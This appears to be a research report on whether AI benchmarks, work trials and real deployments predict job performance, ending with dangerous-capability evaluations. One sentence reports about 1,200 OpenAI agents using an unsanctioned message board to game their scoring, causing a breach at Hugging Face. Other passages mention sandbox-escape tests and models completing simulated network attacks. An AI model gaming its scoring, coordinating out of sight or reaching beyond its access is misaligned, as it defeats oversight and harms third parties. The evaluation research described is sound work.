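General benchmarks are cheap, and developers and independent testers run them on almost every new model. An expensive work trial such as GDPval is therefore worth running only if it provides information that the general scores don't. Employers face the same question when they consider adding a work sample to an ability test. In people, the two kinds of score correlate at only about .38, so the work sample usually adds information. AI models' scores on general benchmarks and work trials correlate much more strongly.

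### One ability or several

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis as of July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting. Eight of the benchmarks are general, including graduate-level science questions and physics problems. The other four resemble work: a set of command-line tasks, a version of GDPval, and two tests in which an AI agent serves simulated customers, one of them set at a bank.

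Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, so Zhu ran the main tests on those. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of .79. The work-like benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

Zhu first tested whether work-like benchmarks measure a separate ability, using factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. If they did, some models would do better on all four work-like benchmarks than their general scores suggest, others would do worse on all four, and the analysis would find a second factor. Zhu kept a factor only if it accounted for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. With each of the 12 benchmarks contributing one unit of variance, the first factor accounted for 9.53 units, against a threshold of 1.79. The second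 accounted for 0.91, against a threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first.

To measure how dominant that factor was, Zhu forced the analysis to extract three factors. The first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so even benchmarks of unrelated abilities would correlate. Removing the trend over time from every benchmark lowered the first factor's share to 59.6%, although with so few configurations the drop could be due to chance. The work-like benchmarks still did not form a factor that met the rule.

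They did group together when Zhu extracted three factors from the date-adjusted scores, but the group was not clearly about work. A general knowledge test that penalises wrong answers was more closely tied to it than either customer service test.

Zhu also tested how well a model's scores on eleven benchmarks predict its score on the remaining one. The table gives average results for the four work-like benchmarks, with the typical error in standard deviations of the score.

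| Basis for the prediction | Variance explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other eleven scores | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors from the other eleven scores | 81% | 0.43 |

Three factors predicted work-like scores slightly better than a single average did, and the gain was too consistent to be chance. The three factors did better with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight general benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The twelve benchmarks therefore seem to contain more information than a single number can capture, but the extra information isn't specifically about work.

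### What the overlap leaves open

Neither of Zhu's tests measures what a work trial adds to general scores. Zhu predicted GDPval from eleven other benchmarks, three of which were also work-like. Zhu acknowledges that predicting all four work-like benchmarks from the general ones alone would have been a sharper test. More importantly, the study has no independent measure of job performance. Hiring researchers could calculate what a work sample adds to an ability test because they had supervisors' ratings of the people tested, but nobody has comparable ratings of how these AI models perform in jobs.

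The overlap does show how much depends on the missing data. Suppose a general benchmark and a work trial predict job performance equally well, with a validity of r each, and correlate with each other at r₁₂. The formula for combining two tests then simplifies to:

combined validity = r × √(2 / (1 + r₁₂))

If each test alone has a validity of .33, using both raises validity to .40 when they correlate at .38, as they do in people, but only to .35 when they correlate at .79. A work trial would then hardly be worth the money. But the trial may be the better predictor. If its validity were .50 and the general benchmark's remained .33, the combined validity would be .51, nearly all of it from the trial. Both cases are compatible with a correlation of .79, so we can't tell from the correlation which is true.

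The correlation of .79 is also higher because it comes from a mix of weak and strong models. A business usually chooses among a few of the best current models, whose scores are much closer together, and this range restriction lowers the correlation. If their general scores varied half as much, the same underlying relationship would produce a correlation of about .54. A work trial is therefore likely to be more informative for choosing between close rivals than the figure of .79 suggests.

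Wan and colleagues compared benchmarks with GDPval more directly, but on only ten models. Besides their simulated interviews, they built a benchmark of 50 work-related requests for each of 43 GDPval occupations and had a language model judge the answers. The models' rankings on these benchmarks correlated on average at .67 with their GDPval rankings for the same occupations. In most comparisons, the occupation benchmarks predicted GDPval at least as well as general benchmarks did.

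This result modestly supports testing models on requests from the occupation itself. With ten models, a single correlation of .67 has a 95% confidence interval from about .1 to .9, and averaging over occupations doesn't narrow it much because the same ten models appear in each. GDPval was again the outcome being predicted, so the comparison can't show which benchmark better predicts job performance.

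### Similar formats and similar scores

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that forecasters could match existing general benchmarks to the requirements of each occupation using the distinct abilities their names suggest, such as reasoning or knowledge. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. They analysed 48 of the benchmarks, after dropping those that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

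The method checks whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept rank models similarly (convergence) and whether benchmarks for different concepts agree less (discrimination). The capability benchmarks passed only the convergence check. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, and only summarisation was distinct from the other concepts. A single ability also predicted answers to individual questions about as well as separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge did.

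The format of a benchmark could matter more than its subject. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. When the researchers sorted scoring formats into just two groups, scored by a language model or not, the effect of concept disappeared.

The label for what a benchmark measures can also be wrong. One question in BBQ, a common test of social bias, describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks.

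All of Desai's benchmarks involve a single request and answer, so the study doesn't cover work trials in which an agent uses tools. But it suggests a problem in showing that such trials measure a distinct ability. Zhu's work-like benchmarks differ from the general ones in format as well as content, since they involve many steps, tools or judgements of quality. If a larger study found that they formed a separate factor, that factor might reflect the format. Testing office and academic knowledge in both formats would be one way to find out.

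### Ranking models and judging a job

Even a perfect correlation between general scores and work-trial scores would not show what score an occupation requires, and neither do the validity coefficients in the invented trials of bookkeepers and paralegals. Zhu's results would not change if a stricter grader took 20 points off every model's score on a work-like benchmark, because the analysis first converts each score to its distance from the benchmark's average.

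The scores in these studies were already relative to other models. Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval rates models by comparing their work with each other's, whereas the original compares it with a professional's. Wan and colleagues had their judge compare each answer with one from o3-mini, an OpenAI model. Even if a model won or lost every comparison with o3-mini, that wouldn't show whether its work was good enough for an employer.

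The percentage of tasks passed can also mislead, although it looks more like an absolute standard. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking benchmark. A score of 38% on that benchmark could therefore reflect no ability at all. The paper also describes a customer service benchmark on which agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Agents scored lower on hard tasks and higher on moderately difficult ones with simulated customers than with real people.

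A general benchmark score can't by itself rank occupations by how well AI could perform them. A model's score on a science exam is the same whether a forecaster is considering bookkeepers or paralegals. To rank those occupations, the forecaster needs data specific to each one, such as a survey of the abilities it requires or a work trial.

Separate tests for each kind of work don't necessarily solve this. Wan's team also ranked the ten models on 143 work activities from O\*NET, using real requests to chatbots. The rankings were similar across activities. One model was clearly ahead in 37 activities, and in 35 of those it was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A buyer who knows which model is best at one activity therefore knows a lot about which is best at another, but a forecaster can't tell from the rankings which activities AI can do to an employer's standard.

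General scores are more useful once a trial has established that standard. Zhu's three factors explained 88% of the variance in GDPval ratings among configurations left out of the fit. A firm that had tried a dozen models on its own bookkeeping, and recorded how much of each model's work it accepted, could use general scores to estimate the result for another model without paying for a new trial. Large errors would still occur. A version of Grok 4.3 that didn't use extended reasoning did more than one standard deviation better on GDPval than predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among those that did much worse. Estimates for a new model stronger than any in the trial would be riskier still, because the firm would be extending the relationship beyond its data.

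### Which work the benchmarks cover

General scores can be compared with performance at work only where someone has built a work trial, and most trials are about computing. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks in total. They had GPT-5 match a sample of 10,288 tasks to O\*NET's job families and work activities. In a check of 90 tasks, two people and the model agreed on about 90% of the matches.

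Computer and mathematical work dominated the benchmarks, although Wang and colleagues put it at only 7.6% of US employment. Wan and colleagues, citing the same study, report that maths and coding topics made up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations made up 3.5% of US jobs. By either figure, the benchmarks are very unrepresentative of the labour market.

The physical nature of other jobs does not fully explain the imbalance. The table compares the estimated digital share of each field's work with the field's share of benchmark tasks.

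| Field | Digital share of work | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers favour work that is easy to specify and check. Benchmarks show a similar bias in the job activities they cover. Many benchmark tasks involve getting information or working with computers, but few involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

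A benchmark with more tasks doesn't necessarily cover a wider range of jobs. WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, has 12,251 tasks but touches only 8.7% of job families. GDPval's 220 public tasks touch 47.8%, although touching a family may mean covering just one of its tasks.

General benchmarks don't claim to sample jobs, so this problem doesn't obviously apply to them. But a forecaster who uses them to predict performance at work has to assume that the relationship between scores and job performance found in well-covered fields also holds elsewhere. Forecasters can check that assumption against many trials in programming, but in management it is mostly a guess.

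### Training towards a published test

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score without improving its work by as much. The simplest way, which may be accidental, is to train the model on text that contains the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects, and flagged 13.8% of its questions as contaminated in this way, including 66.7% in the worst-affected subject. Rewording questions lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics.

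The fall suggests that models partly relied on familiar wording. It may overstate that reliance in law, where a small change in wording can change the answer or make a question harder.

Contamination can distort benchmark scores while barely changing how models rank. Zhu mentions a related study that used benchmark scores to track the quality-adjusted price of AI. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination changed the price trend by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6, but the model rankings with and without those benchmarks had a correlation of .998. Contamination like this would greatly change a forecast that extends the trend, even though it would barely affect a comparison of models.

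Developers can also train a model on new tasks that resemble a benchmark. The model may gain a real skill, but a narrower one than one would infer from its score. Wang and colleagues describe benchmarks as a main driver of agent development, shaping both the tasks developers train agents on and how they test them. If so, AI may improve fastest in the fields that benchmarks already cover, and scores in those fields would be a poor guide to the rest of the labour market.

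Training a model on exam questions weakens forecasts that rely on a past relationship between general scores and work. Suppose models that scored 80 on an exam have typically completed half of a firm's bookkeeping tasks, and models that scored 90 have completed 70%. If a developer raises a model's score from 80 to 90 by training it on exam questions, a forecaster will predict that it can complete 70% of the tasks when it still completes only half. A work trial with new tasks would reveal the error. A published trial is less likely to, since a developer can train a model on bookkeeping tasks as easily as on exam questions. Using tasks the developer hasn't seen guards against this problem in both kinds of test.

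### Being right every time

An average score doesn't show whether a model can repeat its successes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, in sets of four close variants. In one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most lenient and strictest scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

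Models fail more often on these questions than on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also didn't test models with tools or on longer tasks, so the results don't show how often an agent would catch its own mistakes at work.

Small error rates matter when a job repeats the same step many times. If a model reads invoices with 97% accuracy and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of reading 20 invoices without a mistake (.97²⁰). In practice, errors tend to cluster. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Kelly's test, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Because these errors are concentrated in one kind of work, an employer could avoid many of them by not giving such a model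 tasks that involve images.

Humanity's First Exam, a general benchmark, measures consistency, so doing so doesn't require a work trial. Most work trials don't report consistency. GDPval's headline score averages over attempts and tasks, so a model that wins every attempt on 85% of tasks gets the same score as one that wins 85% of attempts on every task. An employer could give the first model the tasks it always does well and keep the rest for people. The second model would win four attempts in a row on any given task only 52% of the time, so someone would have to check all of its work.

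## Evidence from AI doing the job

AI systems now do real work at many companies, and some of the results are public. Forecasters can check work-trial scores against these results, a check that the trials have lacked. A trial score is more useful for forecasting if it agrees with a record of real work.

### Job tryouts

Psychologists call this hiring method a job tryout. The employer hires people with little screening, watches them for six to eight months, and dismisses those who fall short of a set standard. A probationary period is a milder version for people who have already passed the usual tests. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 table lists a validity of .44 for job tryouts, compared with .54 for work samples. Both figures come from the same 1984 review, so the .44 deserves the same caution as the .54.

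On those figures, a job tryout lasting months predicted performance less well than a short test did. A tryout produces plenty of evidence about an employee, but someone has to judge it. Schmidt and Hunter blamed the weaker prediction on supervisors, who dislike dismissing people just below the standard and lower the standard instead.

A firm can drop an AI system after a tryout without the awkwardness of dismissing a person, but the system may be outdated before the tryout ends. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5, so a six-month tryout of Opus 4.5 would have ended months after a better model was available.

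### Experienced programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

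SWE-bench Verified, a leading benchmark made up of bugs and feature requests from real open-source projects, would have suggested a different result. The best models of the time could resolve 40–52% of its issues, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). But the benchmark measures a model working alone, while the programmers had to write instructions, wait for the output and check it against a codebase they already knew well.

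The slowdown did not recur in a larger experiment that METR started in August 2025 and reported on the following February. Programmers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thought both probably understated the benefit, because some programmers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

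The first trial still gives reason to be cautious about surveys. Immediately after doing the work, the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 39 percentage points.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified grades a model's code by running automated tests. On a real project, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the code) reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

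Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points before it.

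The 68% rate comes from reviews of only 47 changes, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty. If the true rate were 61%, the adjusted score in the example would be 56%, and at 75% it would be 45%. An error of that size would change the gap but not eliminate it.

Some rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, even though they had passed the tests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nearly the same number of the 95 issues (61 and 60), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker.

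Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write a project's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. METR found little sign of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests and would have accepted it on only one of 27 issues.

The 24-point gap is a real counterpart to the constants in the invented trials of bookkeepers and paralegals. It applies to only one kind of work on three projects, and a forecaster would also need to know whether it stays the same as models improve. The adjusted maintainer scores rose more slowly than the test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year. When METR included only models that led the field when released, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, well within the margin of error.

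The models also faced a harder test than most human contributors do, because each model had one attempt, whereas a person would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review.

AI work can be useful even if it often fails review. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe leaving Google's model for 11 hours to look for ways to speed up a large program. They rejected four of its optimisations and shipped two, one of which cut the time for a preparation step by about 40% in long sessions. Google published the case to promote the model, so the share of usable optimisations may not be typical. But the engineers only had to review the failed optimisations before discarding them, which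 would be a poor way to treat a person's failed work.

### What AI companies hand to their own agents

OpenAI's figures come from an occupation that its staff know well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published in November, examines how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often the agents finished a task without human help:

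| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are much lower than METR's trials would suggest. In those trials, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about a working week, but agents working alone inside OpenAI failed more than half the time on tasks at most a tenth as long.

Success also varied widely by task within the occupation. From August to mid-October, the agents finished 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. A single success rate for AI researchers would hide this difference, and a work trial made up mostly of one kind of task would produce a very different success rate from a trial of the other.

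The same difference makes the trend hard to interpret. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, agents would finish 36% of the total when a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and 57% when three-fifths were, without having improved at either kind. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. But people who trust the agents more may also give them harder tasks, in which case the agents would have improved more than the figures show.

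The 46% also counts only the tasks that researchers delegated. If they kept half of their two-to-four-hour tasks for themselves, the agents would be finishing 23% of all such tasks. Anthropic has published a figure closer to a share of the whole job. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the time people would spend on them, which is useful for forecasting, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

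Counting only unaided work leaves out much of what agents contribute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports earlier results, from January to July, in which more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, and those have very different consequences for how many researchers a company needs.

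Google DeepMind's figures have the same ambiguity. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of the company's production code by October 2026, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development end to end, although it had begun to automate some parts.

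In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This could be true even if a person still steers nearly every change, because a steered agent may save a lot of time. His statement could also reflect progress since October. The report is better evidence about October because it comes from a formal assessment, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression.

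### Driverless taxis and rare situations

Waymo's driverless taxis have had the longest tryout of any AI system in a single occupation. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries but paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues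 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The crash record and the freeway ban are compatible. An injury-crash rate measures harm averaged over ordinary driving, so a passenger can use it to judge how dangerous a typical ride is. It doesn't count incidents without injuries, and California's regulators also had to consider what the cars would do the next time police blocked a road.

Most work trials are too small to reveal such problems. Suppose a difficult situation comes up in one of every 1,000 tasks in a job. The chance that it appears in a random sample of 30 tasks, the number GDPval has for each occupation, is:

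1 − .999³⁰ = .03

A worker who does ten tasks a day would face that situation two or three times a year. Even a perfect score on 30 tasks is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails 9.5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 30.

Test designers can add rare situations, but the score then no longer represents an ordinary week's work, so they should report results for rare and ordinary tasks separately. They also can't include situations they haven't thought of. A driving examiner doesn't stage a police roadblock, because almost anyone who can handle a car also understands what a patrol car across the lanes means. That assumption is unsafe for a driverless car, which may steer well without recognizing a roadblock.

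Mistakes by an AI system also tend to repeat. Several of Waymo's cars entered the closure, as expected given that they all run similar software. Similarly, if a firm replaced 500 clerks with 500 copies of one model, the copies might all mishandle an unfamiliar form as soon as it arrived, whereas the clerks would make different mistakes on different days.

Even Waymo's record is short for measuring how often the worst outcomes occur. Roughly 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so at that rate human drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over 270 million miles. Few employers will ever have a comparable record for an AI system in an office job, and a new software version can make part of the old record irrelevant.

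### Difficulty that comes from other people

*Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is for someone who already has a clear goal, the necessary materials and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty arises when other people hold the information or have the right to decide, and it can make a simple office task hard. A taxi driver faces less of it because they do most of the job alone.

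In the main example, two companies have merged and someone in human resources has to establish the date from which each employee's service counts. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, the benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, and some of the information may be confidential. With a deadline approaching, it also matters whom that person asks first.

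Either kind of difficulty can occur without the other, as their examples show:

| | Low organisational difficulty | High organisational difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Low technical difficulty | Calculating current stock from a firm's records | Setting service dates after a merger |
| High technical difficulty | Solving an engineering problem from a complete specification | Designing a clinical trial for a new drug |

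Barres and his co-authors looked for organisational conditions in 522 prominent AI benchmarks, taken from industry indices, leading conferences and AI companies' reports. They had Claude Opus 5.5 read the paper or web page describing each benchmark and record which of six conditions the benchmark was said to include: dependence on other tasks, scattered or conflicting information, limits on authority, timing constraints, conflicting interests, and circumstances that change during the work. Only 118 benchmarks (23%) were described as including at least one condition, and about half of those as including just one. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index was described as including any.

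The conditions that do appear are often simplified versions of those in a real office. Of the 66 benchmarks with scattered or conflicting information, only four include any information held by colleagues. More often, the model has to reconcile contradictory documents that it already has. Authority appears in 27 benchmarks, and in 11 of them the model is given a written policy to follow. In a real firm, an employee may have to work out who can approve an unusual purchase, and the answer may change if the price goes up.

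Coverage has grown from one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to a third of those published in 2026. The count may also miss some conditions, because a benchmark's tasks can contain details that its paper doesn't mention. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which makes tests for AI and would benefit from demand for new ones. But every condition identified needed a supporting quotation, so other researchers can check the coding.

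As Barres and colleagues say, the count shows what benchmarks leave out, not what AI systems can't do. They cite τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark that Barres helped create, as evidence that the omission matters. Success on it drops substantially when the agent has to guide a simulated customer through the steps instead of taking them all itself. GPT-5 also scored lower on GDPval when the briefs were shortened, which suggests that models depend on someone else having gathered the context.

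Organisational difficulty could explain part of the gap between trials and real work. Maintainers rejected some working code because it broke conventions that regular contributors would know. But they also rejected code that didn't work, which is a technical failure. The best AI system also failed at more than 80% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which involve no colleagues and no search for missing files.

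Barres and colleagues suggest measuring technical and organisational difficulty separately by keeping the technical task roughly the same and changing the conditions around it. For example, a researcher could first give an AI system the merger problem with every document in one folder, and then spread the same facts among several people who answer questions slowly and disagree. The fall in the success rate would measure the effect of organisational difficulty on that task. Language models could play the colleagues cheaply, but real colleagues might behave differently.

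### Fitting the job to the AI

Firms can reorganise, so they may not need an AI system that can cope with their present organisation. After the merger, the company could put the handbook, the agreement and the benefits records into one system, give an AI agent access to all of it, and have one manager approve the list of dates. This would remove most of the organisational difficulty without any improvement in the AI.

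Electrification is a well-known precedent. The economist Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories gained little from electric motors while they used them to drive the shafts and belts built for steam engines. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned factories to give each machine its own motor. Someone who judged electricity by its performance in a factory designed for steam would have underestimated it.

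AI companies are already reorganising work in this way. The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, and METR's first trial found that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Still, the answer shows that an agent that fails half its tasks can be very valuable to someone who is free to choose the tasks and check the results.

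When AI does the job, people still make the decisions and check the work. Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to put the fix into use. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers a report by OpenAI and academic partners on updating old scientific programs. The agents made the programs faster and easier to maintain, but much of the researchers' work shifted from writing code to checking that the results were still right.

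Barres and colleagues reply that reorganisation doesn't remove organisational difficulty. A team of agents with different roles and information still has to work out which of them knows what and which can overrule the others. If agents produce drafts and code faster, the people and agents who depend on that output have to adjust to one another more often. Agents that coordinate well can still behave badly, so an employer would need to test their conduct as well as their ability. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to try to game their own scoring, which led to a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

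Reorganisation is also easier in some occupations than others. A company can usually rearrange its own files and approvals, but it can't change how a court, a customer or an opposing firm's lawyers work. Some obstacles exist for good reason. In another of Barres's examples, a nurse can't give a routine dose until a doctor has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it. Removing those steps to suit an AI system would also remove protection against a wrong dose.

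A tryout in an unchanged job can make an AI system look less useful than it would be if the job were redesigned around it. Employment data can't yet show how useful it would be then, because a redesign may take years to affect how many people a firm employs. A more informative tryout would let one team reorganize its work around the system while a similar team carried on as before, and compare their output, costs and errors over several months. This would measure how much work each remaining person could get done, even if the system could never do any one person's job.

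## Trials of dangerous capability

An employer can test an AI system by letting it try the job for a month. This isn't an option when the job is breaking into a company's network or making a dangerous virus, because a realistic tryout would cause the harm people want to prevent. Governments and AI companies still have to judge whether a model could do such work, or help a person do it, before they decide how widely to release it. They rely on tests and simulations that stop short of a real attack, and they seldom have real attacks to check the scores against. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs many of these trials.

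Employers mostly care about typical performance, but trials of dangerous capability are concerned with maximum performance, meaning the most a model can do with good tools, many attempts and a determined user. A bookkeeper who gets one set of accounts in ten right is useless, but an attacker who can try ten times may need only one success. Errors also have different consequences. A firm that wrongly rejects a capable AI system loses some savings, while a developer whose trial misses a dangerous capability may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

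### What a negative result is worth

Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. If it can, a trial will detect this 70% of the time. If it can't, the trial will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Among 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability, and the trial misses 90 of them. Of the 700 without it, 665 correctly get a negative result. The chance that a model with a negative result has the capability is therefore:

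90 / (90 + 665) = .12

The negative result lowered the chance that the capability is present from 30% to 12%. A positive result would have raised it to 86%, so the trial is much better at confirming the capability than at ruling it out.

Whether 12% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one. If it is k times as bad, restriction is the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1/(1 + k). At a 12% chance, restriction is better if missing a dangerous model is more than about seven times as bad as restricting a harmless one.

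A second negative result would lower the chance that the model has the capability to about 4% if the two trials made their mistakes independently. But if both trials could miss the capability because they gave the model too little computing time, the second result would barely lower the chance.

The detection rate is the hardest of these assumed numbers to measure, because researchers would need a set of models they already knew to be dangerous.

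### Written tests of expert knowledge

Written tests are the cheapest design and have the lowest fidelity. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment failed, and its designers left out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published in November, places the developer's model among the highest scorers on the text-only questions. It describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The report also gives results for a similar test on human pathogens, but warns that the human scores come from experts who answered subsets of questions matched to their expertise, so they aren't averages over the whole test.

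Models do very well on questions of this kind. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on research into more than 30 AI systems. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AISI report found that the systems' knowledge of chemistry and biology was reaching well beyond PhD level.

A model that can't explain why an experiment failed is unlikely to be much help to the person running it, so low scores used to be reassuring. High scores are harder to interpret because a person still has to understand the model's advice and do the work by hand.

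*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes a little closer to real misuse by studying novices who use AI to do the tests. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks on a computer, typically one each. The results reflect how well people question an AI model and judge its answers, but not how well they work in a laboratory.

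Other dangerous capabilities hardly appear in public benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A quiz is also a poor way to test these capabilities. One AISI benchmark instead has agents try to break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a trial runs.

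### Simulated networks

Researchers can simulate a hacker's working environment fairly realistically. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Each challenge tests specific skills in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out many connected steps, as a real intruder would.

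AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also completed all 32 steps of an attack on a corporate network, in a range called The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that this attack would take a person 20 hours.

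If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, with one try at each, a model would need a 96% chance of success at each step to finish the range in three attempts out of ten (.963³² = .30). With a 73% chance, it would almost never finish. Most steps must therefore be easier than the expert challenges, or the model could recover from its mistakes. Either way, the score on isolated challenges would have been a poor basis for predicting the result on the range.

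*AgentCyberRange* (2026) likewise argues that tests of isolated skills don't fully show when an AI system that can find flaws can also take over a network. In June, it concluded that leading AI systems were not yet reliable autonomous attackers. That conclusion was out of date by 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a way in.

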